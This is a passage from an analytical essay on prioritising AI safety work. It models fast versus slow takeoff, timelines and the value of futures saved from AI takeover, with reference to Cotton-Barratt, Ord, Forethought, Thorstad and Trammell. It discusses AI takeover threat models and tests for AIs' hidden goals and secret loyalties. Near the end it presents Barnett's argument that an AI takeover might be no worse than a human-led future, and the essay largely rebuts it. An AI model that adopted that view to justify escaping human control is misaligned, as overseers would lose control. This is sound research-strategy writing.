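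Cost could also reverse the result. In the original example, suppose raising p by five points costs $10 million and raising v by five points costs $30 million. Each $10 million then adds 0.015 if spent on preventing takeover and about 0.012 if spent on improving the future. The two would be equal if raising v by five points cost about $23 million. Raising p may well be cheaper, because researchers can test an AI system directly but can't run a trial of how civilisation will choose its values. But Forethought notes that people have publicly analysed AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment in depth for only a few years, so there may be cheap progress left to make.

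The future after an AI takeover might also be worth more or less than zero. If the AI caused enormous suffering, so that the future was worth −0.2, raising p by five percentage points would add 0.05 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.025. That is still less than 0.035, but the gap is much smaller. If the AI created something of value, preventing takeover would matter less than the simple product suggests.

Some projects affect both p and v. A method that made AI more obedient might raise p by five points but also make coups easier. If that lowered v by two points, V would be unchanged at 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.21. A test that exposed secret loyalties as well as unintended goals might raise p by five points and v by two. V would then be 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.24, twice the gain from raising p alone by five points.

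## The case for preparing for fast takeoff even if it is unlikely

For somebody who puts the chance of fast takeoff at only 10% or 20%, the best argument for prioritising it is that safety work could make an unusually large difference there. A test that exposed an AI's secret loyalties, for example, would be most valuable in a future where nobody else had time to invent one. Fast takeoff might be such a future, and if so, work on it could make enough difference to deserve priority even though fast takeoff is unlikely.

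### Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff would probably go better than a fast one, mainly because people would do more to make it safe. Researchers today don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may prove useless. During a slow takeoff they could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times as valuable. Far more people would also join them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if public support were as strong as it is for action on climate change, people could do perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as they had done before.

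A fast takeoff would be over before most of those people could help. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore advise safety researchers to focus on this scenario as a hedge, though they hope it won't happen.

They make an exception for broad strategy, because if slow takeoff is so much safer, people should try to bring it about wherever they can. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain's structure. Some safety researchers had argued against it because it would be hard to understand and control. But such an opaque system might also struggle to improve itself, which would make fast takeoff less likely.

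Suppose fast takeoff has a 20% chance of happening, and the chance of a good outcome is 30% in a fast takeoff and 60% in a slow one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 54%. Suppose also that neuromorphic AI would cut the chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff to 20%, but cut the chance of fast takeoff to 5%. The overall chance of a good outcome would rise to 58%. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would consider only the fall from 30% to 20% and oppose the change.

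Cotton-Barratt and Ord also worry that drawing attention to self-improving AI could encourage people to build it. With the same starting figures, research that adds one percentage point to the chance of success in a fast takeoff raises the overall chance of success by only 0.2 points, while making fast takeoff one percentage point more likely lowers it by 0.3 points. Research for fast takeoff could therefore do net harm if the attention it drew made fast takeoff even slightly more likely.

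### The rule behind the argument

The essay contains no equations, but its reasoning fits a simple rule. Let E be all the safety work that people will do before they need a solution. If each doubling of E adds the same amount to the chance of success, that chance grows in line with k · ln(E), where k measures how much difference work makes. The slope of ln(E) is 1/E, so a little extra work adds k/E per unit. It helps only if the scenario happens, which has probability p, so its expected value is

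k · p / E

If fast takeoff has a 20% chance and would receive 1 unit of work, while slow takeoff has an 80% chance and would receive 10 units, extra work is worth 0.2k per unit on fast takeoff and 0.08k per unit on slow takeoff. Extra work on fast takeoff is therefore worth 2.5 times as much. If slow takeoff would receive 100 units, it is worth 25 times as much.

Fast takeoff is the better target whenever

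E(slow) / E(fast) > p(slow) / p(fast)

If the chance of fast takeoff is 20%, prioritising work on it is justified only if slow takeoff attracts more than 4 times as much work. That threshold rises to 19 times at 5%, which is near the bottom of the defensible range, and to 99 times at 1%. If Cotton-Barratt and Ord are right that the difference could be a factor of hundreds, even a 1% chance could be enough to justify prioritising fast takeoff.

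This advantage shrinks as more people work on fast takeoff. If slow takeoff receives 10 units and the chance of a fast takeoff is 20%, the two scenarios become equally good targets once fast takeoff has 2.5 units. Cotton-Barratt and Ord already thought in 2014 that the safety community was concentrating on fast takeoff, and that this was sensible, so a researcher joining today needs to know what everyone else is working on before applying the rule.

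The factor of hundreds also dates from 2014, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and very few people worked on AI safety. If a slow takeoff would have brought 300 times as much work as people had done by then, and the total has since grown 15-fold, a slow takeoff would now bring only 20 times the existing total. At a 20% chance of fast takeoff, the advantage of working on it would fall from 75-fold to 5-fold. That is still large, but less favourable assumptions could eliminate it.

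A low probability of fast takeoff also reduces the value of safety work as a whole, which is easy to miss when comparing fast and slow takeoff. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias, 2017), Hanson argued that the main reason to worry about AI risk so early was the possibility of a sudden takeoff by a single project, which he had debated with Yudkowsky. Without such a takeoff, he saw no clear reason why law, competition, social norms and politics couldn't keep AI under control, as they mostly do with companies and cities. He concluded that anyone who thinks such a takeoff is improbable may have much less reason to work on AI risk now.

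Hanson, Cotton-Barratt and Ord could all be right. If the chance of fast takeoff falls from 20% to 1%, the value of extra work on it falls from 0.2k to 0.01k. With 100 units going to slow takeoff, extra work there is worth 0.0099k, so a safety researcher should still very slightly prefer fast takeoff. But the best available safety work would do only a twentieth as much good as it did at 20%, and an altruist who is free to choose may do more good in another field.

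### Whether returns are logarithmic

The logarithm comes from not knowing how hard a problem is. If a solution is equally likely to take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years of research, going from 10 years to 100 is as likely to solve the problem as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes a hundredth of the additional research. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives the same pattern by assuming that a problem's importance and tractability stay constant as people spend more on it, which may not be true of AI safety.

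In an essay on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt finds evidence for the pattern across whole fields. In the United States, for example, new drug approvals have accumulated at a roughly steady rate even though spending has grown exponentially. He expects the law to fail in very new fields, where returns may be higher. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones.

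AI safety is young enough that square-root returns are a serious possibility. The value of extra work would then be proportional to p/√E, and crowding would matter less. With 10 units of work going to slow takeoff, slow takeoff is a slightly better target than fast (0.25 against 0.2). With 100 units, fast takeoff is still the better target, but by 2.5 times instead of 25. If the probability of fast takeoff is 20%, it is the better target only when slow takeoff gets more than 16 times as much work, instead of 4. At 5%, the threshold rises to 361 times, which even the 2014 essay's "hundreds" might not reach.

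### When fast takeoff is nearly hopeless

The basic comparison also assumes that k is the same in both scenarios. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to think k won't vary much. If one problem's difficulty could lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude and another's anywhere across six, their values of k differ only by a factor of two. This could reduce a 25-fold advantage to about 12-fold, but couldn't reverse it.

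It is different if a solution is known to need some minimum amount of work. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task with a repetitive, predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can succeed with less, so the first 999 units don't raise the chance of success.

Fast takeoff could be in this position if warning comes late. Suppose a solution needs at least 5 units of work, perhaps because researchers have to run long tests on nearly human-level systems, and a fast takeoff leaves time for only 1. An extra tenth of a unit done early would then achieve nothing, however neglected the scenario is, even though the shortage of time seemed to make early work so valuable.

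Nobody knows the minimum. If there is a 90% chance that it can't be reached in a fast takeoff, and the rule holds otherwise, extra work on fast takeoff keeps a tenth of its value. If 10 units go to slow takeoff, fast takeoff's 2.5-fold advantage becomes 0.25, so slow takeoff is four times as good a target. If 100 units go to slow takeoff, fast takeoff is still 2.5 times as good. The larger the difference in effort, the more pessimistic about fast takeoff one has to be to favour work on slow takeoff. The best choice also depends on who is choosing, because a large funder might be able to pay for the missing 4 units, while a single researcher can't.

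A reader made a similar point in a comment on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, suggesting that the argument might depend on how good our chances are in each kind of takeoff. The reply was that this should make only a modest difference, because nobody has robust arguments about how hard the problem is. Even if a graph of success against effort looks steepest in the middle, early work may add the most if the effort axis is logarithmic. For example, if the chance of success after E units of work is E/(E + 10), it reaches 50% at 10 units, but the first unit adds 9 percentage points and the eleventh only 2.4. This is a good answer to someone who merely thinks the odds are low, but it doesn't help if success requires a minimum amount of work that a fast takeoff leaves no time to do.

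### Early work that attracts later work

So far the rule assumes that work done today doesn't change how much is done later. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt also considers a field that grows in proportion to its past work, because early researchers write the textbooks, train students and persuade others to join. If such a field is made 1% bigger today, it stays 1% bigger than it would otherwise have been. Under logarithmic returns, that 1% adds k · ln(1.01), or about 0.01k, to the chance of success, whether the field ends up with 1 unit of work or 100.

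The advantage of working on the neglected scenario then disappears, and only each scenario's probability and the amount of past work on it matter. If both start with the same amount of past work, a 20% chance of fast takeoff makes work on slow takeoff four times as valuable, even though slow takeoff will eventually attract far more people.

The truth is probably between these extremes. Many people who joined during a slow takeoff would have joined anyway, because the danger had become obvious. Others would need supervisors and existing research to build on. A researcher who solves a narrow technical problem and trains nobody fits the original rule fairly well, but someone who starts a doctoral programme may do more good in a slow takeoff.

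Two smaller adjustments could reduce the 2.5-fold advantage of working on fast takeoff. If success in a fast takeoff would lead to a future half as valuable as success in a slow one would, the advantage falls to 1.25. If work aimed at either scenario is half as useful in the other, the advantage falls from 2.5 to about 1.3, and if it is equally useful in both, the researcher doesn't have to choose.

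### Whether warning matters more than speed

E depends on how much work people do, which depends on more than the speed of takeoff. In the discussion of *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a commenter gives fast and slow takeoff equal odds and expects ten times as much funding in the slow case. Under the rule, that makes fast takeoff ten times as good a target. A reply points out that speed matters less than whether people get enough warning and can move resources quickly enough to use it.

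This reply is right, and it can reverse the usual view that fast takeoff is more neglected than slow takeoff. A three-month takeoff after five years of public alarm might receive more safety work than a ten-year takeoff in which people lost influence so gradually that few worried. Governments have already had one prominent warning, from Hinton, Bengio and others in September 2026. If they respond with serious funding before takeoff begins, fast takeoff will be less neglected than Cotton-Barratt and Ord assumed.

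In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, from 2019, Hanson thought people would see concrete signs of problems before it was too late and would know more by then, so there had to be a compelling reason to spend resources immediately. The case for waiting was stronger then, when AI systems did almost no AI research. It also depends on whether spending later can replace early work.

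Participants in the discussion of *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* disagreed about whether more resources can make up for less time. One held that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not time. Another answered that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have invented general relativity fifty times as fast. A third suggested that the output of a software project is roughly time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, increasing a team from 100 people to 10,000 only doubles its yearly output.

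If safety research is like this, a huge influx of researchers in a slow takeoff would add less than it seems. Suppose 100 people work for ten years before takeoff, followed either by a fast takeoff that allows no more work or by ten more years with 10,000 people. If the original team does 1 unit of work a year and the larger team does 2, the total is 10 units with a fast takeoff and 30 with a slow one. Slow takeoff gets only three times as much work, so at a 20% chance of fast takeoff, slow takeoff is the slightly better target. Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge that some work has to happen in sequence, but they expect the quantity of extra work to matter more. They could be right if the problem splits into many parts, or if separate teams can each try their own approach.

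AI systems could also do safety research during a fast takeoff. Ten thousand of them working at the speed of a human researcher for three months would do 2,500 researcher-years of work. This might be far more than humans had done beforehand, although people would need to trust the results and have time to use them. Preparing ways to check this work may therefore help more than trying to solve every problem in advance.

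### How people weight scenarios today

Most current proposals weight scenarios by when powerful AI will arrive, not by how long takeoff will last. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report is an early example. It compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Using median guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he took the early scenario to be 0.22 times as likely as the later one, and present-day work to be 1.5 times as relevant to it. The later scenario would receive 10 times as much work. The comparison comes to

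0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much. In his second model, in which early work attracts later work, the later scenario came out about one and a half times as valuable. The guesses also varied enormously. Combining the lowest ones in the first model gives about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt himself concluded only that the two scenarios were of broadly similar value, with a weak case for doing more on the early one.

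*Timelines to what?* (2026), a post from Multiplier, suggests estimating when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then adjusting for how much influence one's work has in each period. It starts with Ryan Greenblatt's estimates, which put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The post then triples the first figure and divides the last by three because, if the decisions come early, fewer people will have worked on the problem and today's researchers can better predict which companies and techniques will matter. Rescaled to total 100%, the shares are about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

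The result here depends mostly on the multipliers, which the post admits may be totally wrong. They are crude adaptations of answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey. The post applies them to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. In a simple version of the calculation, where work affects only decisions made in the same period, the student gives up 15 points of importance before 2029 and gains 40% of the next 45 points, which is 18, so the degree is worthwhile. But multiplying the first 15 points by 1.2 would cancel that advantage, so a multiplier far below three could change the decision.

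Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, is more cautious about moving everyone towards the early scenarios. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for an early arrival. But professionals already working on AI risk seem to him to be hedging strongly against it, and some may even be betting on it. Founding an organisation or a research field takes years to pay off, but can have very large effects if there is time. Ord's view fits the rule well, because the rule gives people less reason to focus on a scenario once many others are doing so.

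The best weighting also depends on what someone has to offer, so no single multiplier suits all kinds of effort. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start immediately would probably do the most to prevent AI takeover by focusing on the shorter end of timelines between two and ten years. Funders should look towards the longer end, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years.

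### From short timelines to fast takeoff

None of these multipliers applies directly to fast takeoff, because if timelines were short but takeoff was slow, new researchers would have plenty of time to join after takeoff began.

Short timelines and fast takeoff tend to go together. According to Forethought, one reason is that AI can probably automate improvements to software before it automates the production of chips, and software improves faster. Another is that if each gain in intelligence is difficult and expensive, human-level AI will arrive later and progress beyond it will be slower.

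Short timelines and fast takeoff are only loosely linked, though, so the case for prioritising short timelines gives weaker support to prioritising fast takeoff. Suppose short timelines have a 30% chance, and takeoff is fast in half of those worlds but in only a tenth of the worlds with longer timelines. Fast takeoff then has a 22% chance overall. If work does three times as much good in short-timeline worlds, whatever the takeoff speed, the average multiplier is about 2.4 for fast takeoff and 1.4 for slow. The threefold advantage for short timelines therefore gives fast takeoff only about a 1.7-fold advantage over slow. An argument for prioritising fast takeoff in particular needs separate evidence about how much safety work people could do once takeoff had begun.

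Hedging against fast takeoff also differs from hedging against short timelines. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2029, researchers who prepared for it to arrive by then can turn to longer timelines. But fast takeoff remains possible until takeoff is under way, so researchers who prepare for it may have to keep that work ready for decades.

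## What the future is worth in the worlds such work would save

The leverage argument mostly compares how much a unit of effort adds to the chance of avoiding disaster. The value of that added chance depends on what happens afterwards.

### Which worlds the work saves

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford University, explained in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018) why the average value of the future may be the wrong figure to use. Efforts to prevent a catastrophe make a difference only in worlds where the catastrophe would otherwise happen, and those worlds may be better or worse than average.

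Trammell illustrates this with an extreme case about war. Suppose that human violence will either keep declining until it disappears, in which case the future would be wonderful, or that people will always be prone to rage, in which case it would be dreadful. Preventing a war that would end the world then mostly saves violent worlds, because peaceful ones seldom have such wars. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either kind, so deflecting one saves worlds that are about average. Someone could therefore expect the future to be good overall and support asteroid deflection, but still oppose efforts to prevent nuclear war.

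In a slow takeoff, a society that has ten years and thousands of researchers but would still lose control of AI without one more project is probably careless in other ways too. An AI takeover during a fast takeoff is weaker evidence of carelessness, because even a careful society might not have time to prevent it.

Suppose careful and careless worlds are equally common. Without an AI takeover, the future is worth 0.6 in a careful world and 0.2 in a careless one, where 1 is the best possible future. If takeoff is slow, the risk of AI takeover is 5% in careful worlds and 40% in careless ones. If takeoff is fast, the risks are 50% and 60%. Suppose also that a research project removes a tenth of the risk in every case. Out of 1,000 worlds of each kind, it saves 5 careful and 40 careless worlds if takeoff is slow, and their futures are worth about 0.24 on average. If takeoff is fast, it saves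 50 careful and 60 careless worlds, and their futures are worth about 0.38 on average.

This favours work on fast takeoff, unless the speed itself makes the future much worse. In the example, the advantage disappears if a fast takeoff leaves surviving worlds less than about 64% as good as they would otherwise have been. That could easily happen, since a fast takeoff makes coups easier and gives people less time to decide which values to lock in.

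Developers also have to use the research. A published test for hidden goals helps mainly in worlds where developers would run it but would not have invented it themselves. If careless developers used the research only half as often as the example assumes, the saved worlds would be worth about 0.28 on average in a slow takeoff and 0.45 in a fast one.

Vinding suggests that effort may be more likely to succeed if AI grows slowly, citing Trammell's post. The post supports this only indirectly, because it is about the value of the worlds people save and doesn't discuss the speed of AI development. It does support Vinding's more cautious point that higher stakes in fast scenarios would not be enough to show that effort should go to them.

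Trammell also considers what we can infer about the world that is saved when a catastrophe is prevented through some earlier change. If a programme prevents a war by making people more cooperative, the world it saves is probably a more cooperative one. Likewise, if governments prevent an AI takeover by agreeing on a treaty and enforcing it, that is some evidence that they can cope with later problems. A technical fix that one company installs without telling anyone is much weaker evidence.

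One reader replied that the long-run value of the future depends mostly on very general facts, such as agents' tendency to seek what makes them happy more often than what makes them miserable. If so, it matters little which world gets saved. Trammell accepted that a full analysis might support this, but thought somebody should do it first.

His point would also matter less if nearly all futures were either very good or very bad, whatever anyone does, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls Dichotomy. If every world that avoided catastrophe were very good, it would matter little which of them the research saved. But avoiding an AI takeover doesn't guarantee a very good future, since a dictator could still seize power the following year.

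### Forethought's estimate for three dates

Forethought's January 2026 note on short timelines gives numerical estimates of the value of a future without AI takeover, comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. These worlds are defined by their timelines rather than their takeoff speed, though the note predicts slower takeoff at the later dates. It assumes that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, so it measures a future's worth by its chance of being one of these.

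Four things have to go right. Control of nearly all the world's resources must not fall to fewer than about 20 people. Humanity must avoid other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and great-power war. Enough of the people with power must have values that would become roughly the best ones after careful reflection. And they must actually reflect well and strike good bargains with people who hold other values. A fifth factor covers anything else needed and is set to 1 for every date.

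The note's authors, Mia and Will, made separate estimates. Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and on everything in the rows above having gone right.

| | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
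| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

For 2027, Mia's overall figure is nearly five times Will's. Most of the gap comes from the row on values, where Will gives some weight to the view that only people who already lean towards utilitarianism have good enough values. (Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being.) The disagreement largely cancels out when each author compares one date with another, and both rank 2035 first.

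Preventing an AI takeover is worth about 1.3 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Mia's figures (0.27/0.21), and about 1.5 times as much on Will's (0.068/0.044). If a project would cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline, the same effort would do more good on the 2027 timeline only if it cut the risk there by more than 1.3 points on Mia's figures, or 1.5 on Will's. Someone choosing which timeline to focus on would also have to consider how likely each one is.

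One of the published totals seems to be a slip. Mia's factors for 2045 give

0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 ≈ 0.157

instead of 0.14. This lowers the ratio between her values for 2035 and 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75. Work for 2045 therefore has to cut takeover risk by about 75% more than work for 2035, not 93% more. Will's total for 2045 is also very slightly off, at 0.043 instead of 0.042. Neither correction changes the ranking of the dates.

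The figures for concentration of power show why the middle date does best. For 2027, Mia gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage and the United States an 85% chance. She expects extreme concentration of power in about 50% of the Chinese cases and 22% of the American ones, so the total risk is

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 ≈ 0.24.

By 2045 the American part of this risk has fallen from about 19 percentage points to about 2. But the Chinese part has risen from 5 points to 25, because she now gives China a 50% chance of the advantage.

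China's growing influence depends on the date rather than on how long takeoff lasts, so it makes more sense to hold each country's chances fixed when comparing a fast takeoff with a slow one at the same date. With the 2027 chances and the 2045 coup risk of 7%, Mia's total risk would be about 11% instead of 24%. Part of that fall reflects better preparation rather than slower takeoff. Even so, comparing the three dates probably understates how much a slower takeoff would reduce the danger of extreme concentration of power.

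These figures are also hard to apply to work that prevents takeover. Mia reasons that a society that got through a short timeline without a coup or an AI takeover must have been unusually competent, so she raises her estimate of how well it would do next. This makes sense if the society got through by itself, but if it survived only because of one extra research project, its survival is weaker evidence of competence.

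The careful and careless worlds show how much this can matter. Among worlds that avoid takeover without the project, the average value is about 0.45 if takeoff is slow and 0.42 if it is fast, so slow takeoff looks slightly better. Among the worlds the project saves, the averages are 0.24 and 0.38, so fast takeoff looks much better. Forethought estimates the average for all worlds without a takeover, but a funder deciding whether to support the project needs the average for the worlds the project would save.

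Mia and Will acknowledge that their numbers are rough and call several of them "illegible guesses". At first they expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic. By the end this no longer seemed obvious to them, particularly once they had considered China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The general point about takeover impact matters more to them than the figures.

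Even if the estimate is correct, it weakens the leverage argument without overturning it. If crowding makes work on fast takeoff 2.5 times as effective as work on slow takeoff, dividing by 1.29 or 1.54 still leaves it 1.9 or 1.6 times as effective. If work on fast takeoff were only 1.2 times as effective to begin with, dividing by either number would eliminate its advantage.

Forethought advises experienced people to focus on shorter timelines than funders do, based on who can meet the 29% or 54% threshold. It thinks researchers and policymakers who can start now would plausibly meet it, because skilled people are likely to be scarcer than money on a short timeline. Funders have more to gain from a slower takeoff, which may give them a long time to pay for human-level AI researchers under human control. They could run as many equally skilled copies as they could afford, without recruiting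 or training anyone. For work aimed at trajectory impact, Forethought tentatively recommends later dates such as 2045, when takeover is less likely.

### Whether the saved future would last

Preventing one takeover is worth much less if another follows. A test might catch a dangerous model in March, and the same company might train another in June. Suppose five models come one after another, each with a 20% chance of taking over. The chance of surviving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Eliminating the 20% risk from the first model raises that chance to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, a gain of only 8 percentage points.

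Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, develops this idea into a challenge to all work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence is worth v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is

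v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival secures this century, worth v, and the chance of later ones, worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is

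f·r × v/r = f·v

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more to remove, but also that the people saved are likely to die out sooner, and these two effects cancel out.

Removing half of a large risk is harder than removing half of a small one, so comparing reductions in percentage points may be fairer. But this strengthens the challenge, because cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

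Thorstad's model holds the value of a century constant, but civilisation might grow. In the later published version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, he lets the value of a century rise with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as the present one. With a 20% risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 present centuries. If value rises with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed, the gain is about 60 present centuries. These gains are much larger than in the constant-value model, but still tiny compared with the millions of years in Gloor's argument.

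The best reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be going through what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls a time of perils, after which risk falls to a much lower level. If the danger lasts only for this century and the later risk is s per century, the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk becomes

f·v × r/s

If risk stays at 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century. If risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, the same reduction is worth 20 centuries, and if it falls to 0.01%, 200 centuries.

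This reply depends on showing that the risk would fall soon. With a later risk of 0.1%, the gain is 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, about 3 if it lasts ten, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

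The fall in risk also has to be very large. Ord puts the risk of extinction or lasting ruin from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 0.01% per century, so the total risk can't drop to that level unless the risks people create almost vanish. Thorstad doubts that any familiar trend could achieve this. Growing wisdom is too vague, and settling other planets would protect people from asteroids much better than from a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach Mars. If dangerous new technology explains why risk is high now, more powerful technology might raise it further. In the 2022 version he thought the time-of-perils hypothesis was probably false, but in the published version he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

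In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This possibility is the most relevant to AI takeover, and the prospect of lock-in gives it some support. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that lock-in may well come within our lifetimes. If an institution run by aligned AI could protect itself for millions of years, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think feasible, it could presumably also prevent later takeovers. One success would then be worth vastly more than f·v.

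But a locked-in future isn't necessarily a good one. The same powers of surveillance and enforcement that stop anyone building a dangerous AI would also protect a dictatorship. Someone who relies on this reply therefore has to show that the arrangement that keeps risk low would also be worth keeping. A locked-in future is probably better valued at a quarter of a good future than at the full amount. A group of governments that enforced a treaty might keep risk low without a single ruler, though it could also break up.

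The case for prioritising fast takeoff also requires that risk fall at least as reliably after a fast takeoff as after a slow one. A fast takeoff might help by shortening the period just before superintelligence, which could be unusually dangerous. Forethought suggests that AI-designed diseases may arrive in this period before the defences against them, and that great powers may be tempted into war. If each such year adds a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten years add about 10%, while six months add only about 0.5%. But governments would then have only six months to build the institutions needed to keep later risk low.

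*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises the related objection that cutting the risk of early extinction may mostly turn doomed worlds into only slightly better ones, without making an enormously valuable future much more likely. This is plausible if a society survives by luck and remains as careless as before, but less so if the safety work has lasting effects, for example by producing a trustworthy AI that can supervise its successors.

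### What an AI takeover would cost

Thorstad's model treats the end of humanity as the end of all value. An asteroid that killed everyone might come close to ending all value, but an AI that took over would still exist afterwards. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who has criticised the usual case for delaying AI, argues that this difference matters a great deal.

Barnett accepts that preventing extinction by an asteroid is worth almost any delay, because extinction would destroy nearly all future value while a delay would only postpone it. He rejects the same argument for AI takeover, because the AIs could go on to build a civilisation across many galaxies that might contain an enormous number of minds whose lives go well. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally has no reason to prefer human minds to artificial ones. Barnett suspects that people who treat an AI takeover as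 equivalent to extinction really value the human species for its own sake.

Barnett says a takeover would be terrible for the people alive at the time if it killed them. But he thinks those people also have a lot to lose from delaying advanced AI, since it might cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. He accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that AIs would not be conscious, or that their goals would lead to less happiness than ours, but he complains that people rarely present evidence for either claim. Many effective altruists hold theories on which consciousness depends on how a mind processes information, not on whether it is made of cells, and those theories give no obvious reason to deny that AIs could be conscious.

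Barnett's complaint about the harm done by delay doesn't apply to technical research that makes AI safer without slowing it down. His comparison of AI and human civilisations is still relevant, because the benefit of preventing takeover is the difference in value between a future with humans in control and one without. Forethought's scale puts the future after a takeover at zero. If that future instead had a 2% chance of being close to the best possible, the benefit of preventing takeover would fall by about 10% on Mia's 2027 figures (from 0.21 to 0.19) and by about 45% on Will's (from 0.044 to 0.024). People who are pessimistic about human-led futures therefore have much more reason to worry about his argument than optimists do.

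It also means that work on short timelines must cut takeover risk by more to be worth as much as work on longer ones. Subtracting the same 2% from the values for 2035 gives 0.25 on Mia's figures and 0.048 on Will's. Work on the 2027 timeline would then have to cut the risk by about 32% more than work on the 2035 timeline on Mia's figures (up from 29%), and by 100% more on Will's (up from 54%).

*Losing the Future*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, replies to the hope that AIs would create much of what we value. It argues that the main reason to expect minds in the distant future to have any particular feature is that something wants them to have it. Humans judge what is worth finding out partly through instincts and emotions such as curiosity, but an AI could make the same judgements by other means. An AI with no interest in joy would have no reason to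 fill its civilisation with minds that feel it.

Humans want at least some of the things that make human lives go well, and nobody has shown that a misaligned AI would want anything similar. This is a strong objection to assuming that a human-led future and one after an AI takeover would be about equally good. It also counts against Barnett's view that we should suspend judgement because an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours. The objection is weaker if any sufficiently capable mind would feel happiness and suffering as a by-product, or if systems trained on human writing keep some human concerns even when they disobey their developers. The future after a takeover is therefore probably worth much less on average than a human-led one, but it would be overconfident to set its value at exactly zero.

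The comparison is closer for altruists who mainly want to prevent suffering. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines suffering risks as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) objects to treating human control as good and loss of control as bad. He thinks it unclear which carries the greater risk of extreme suffering. He cites Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, who gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI.

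Vinding mentions the long record of human moral failings as one reason to be pessimistic about human control. Another is that competition might produce suffering whoever is in charge. He concludes that avoiding horrific outcomes under human control is about as urgent as avoiding them under AI control.

One reader objected that Vinding had not justified this equality, because a superintelligence would be far more powerful than humanity and could therefore cause far more suffering. But humans who kept control would have an obedient superintelligence, so both futures would contain about the same power and would differ in how it was used. Humans may be cruel, but many of them also care about preventing suffering, and a misaligned AI might not care at all.

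Tomasik's 52% measures his confidence that human control would lead to less suffering, not how much less, so it doesn't show that little is at stake either. Suppose human control would prevent 30 units of suffering if he is right and cause an extra 10 if he is wrong. The expected benefit is then 0.52 × 30 − 0.48 × 10 = 10.8 units. If both figures were 10, it would be only 0.4.

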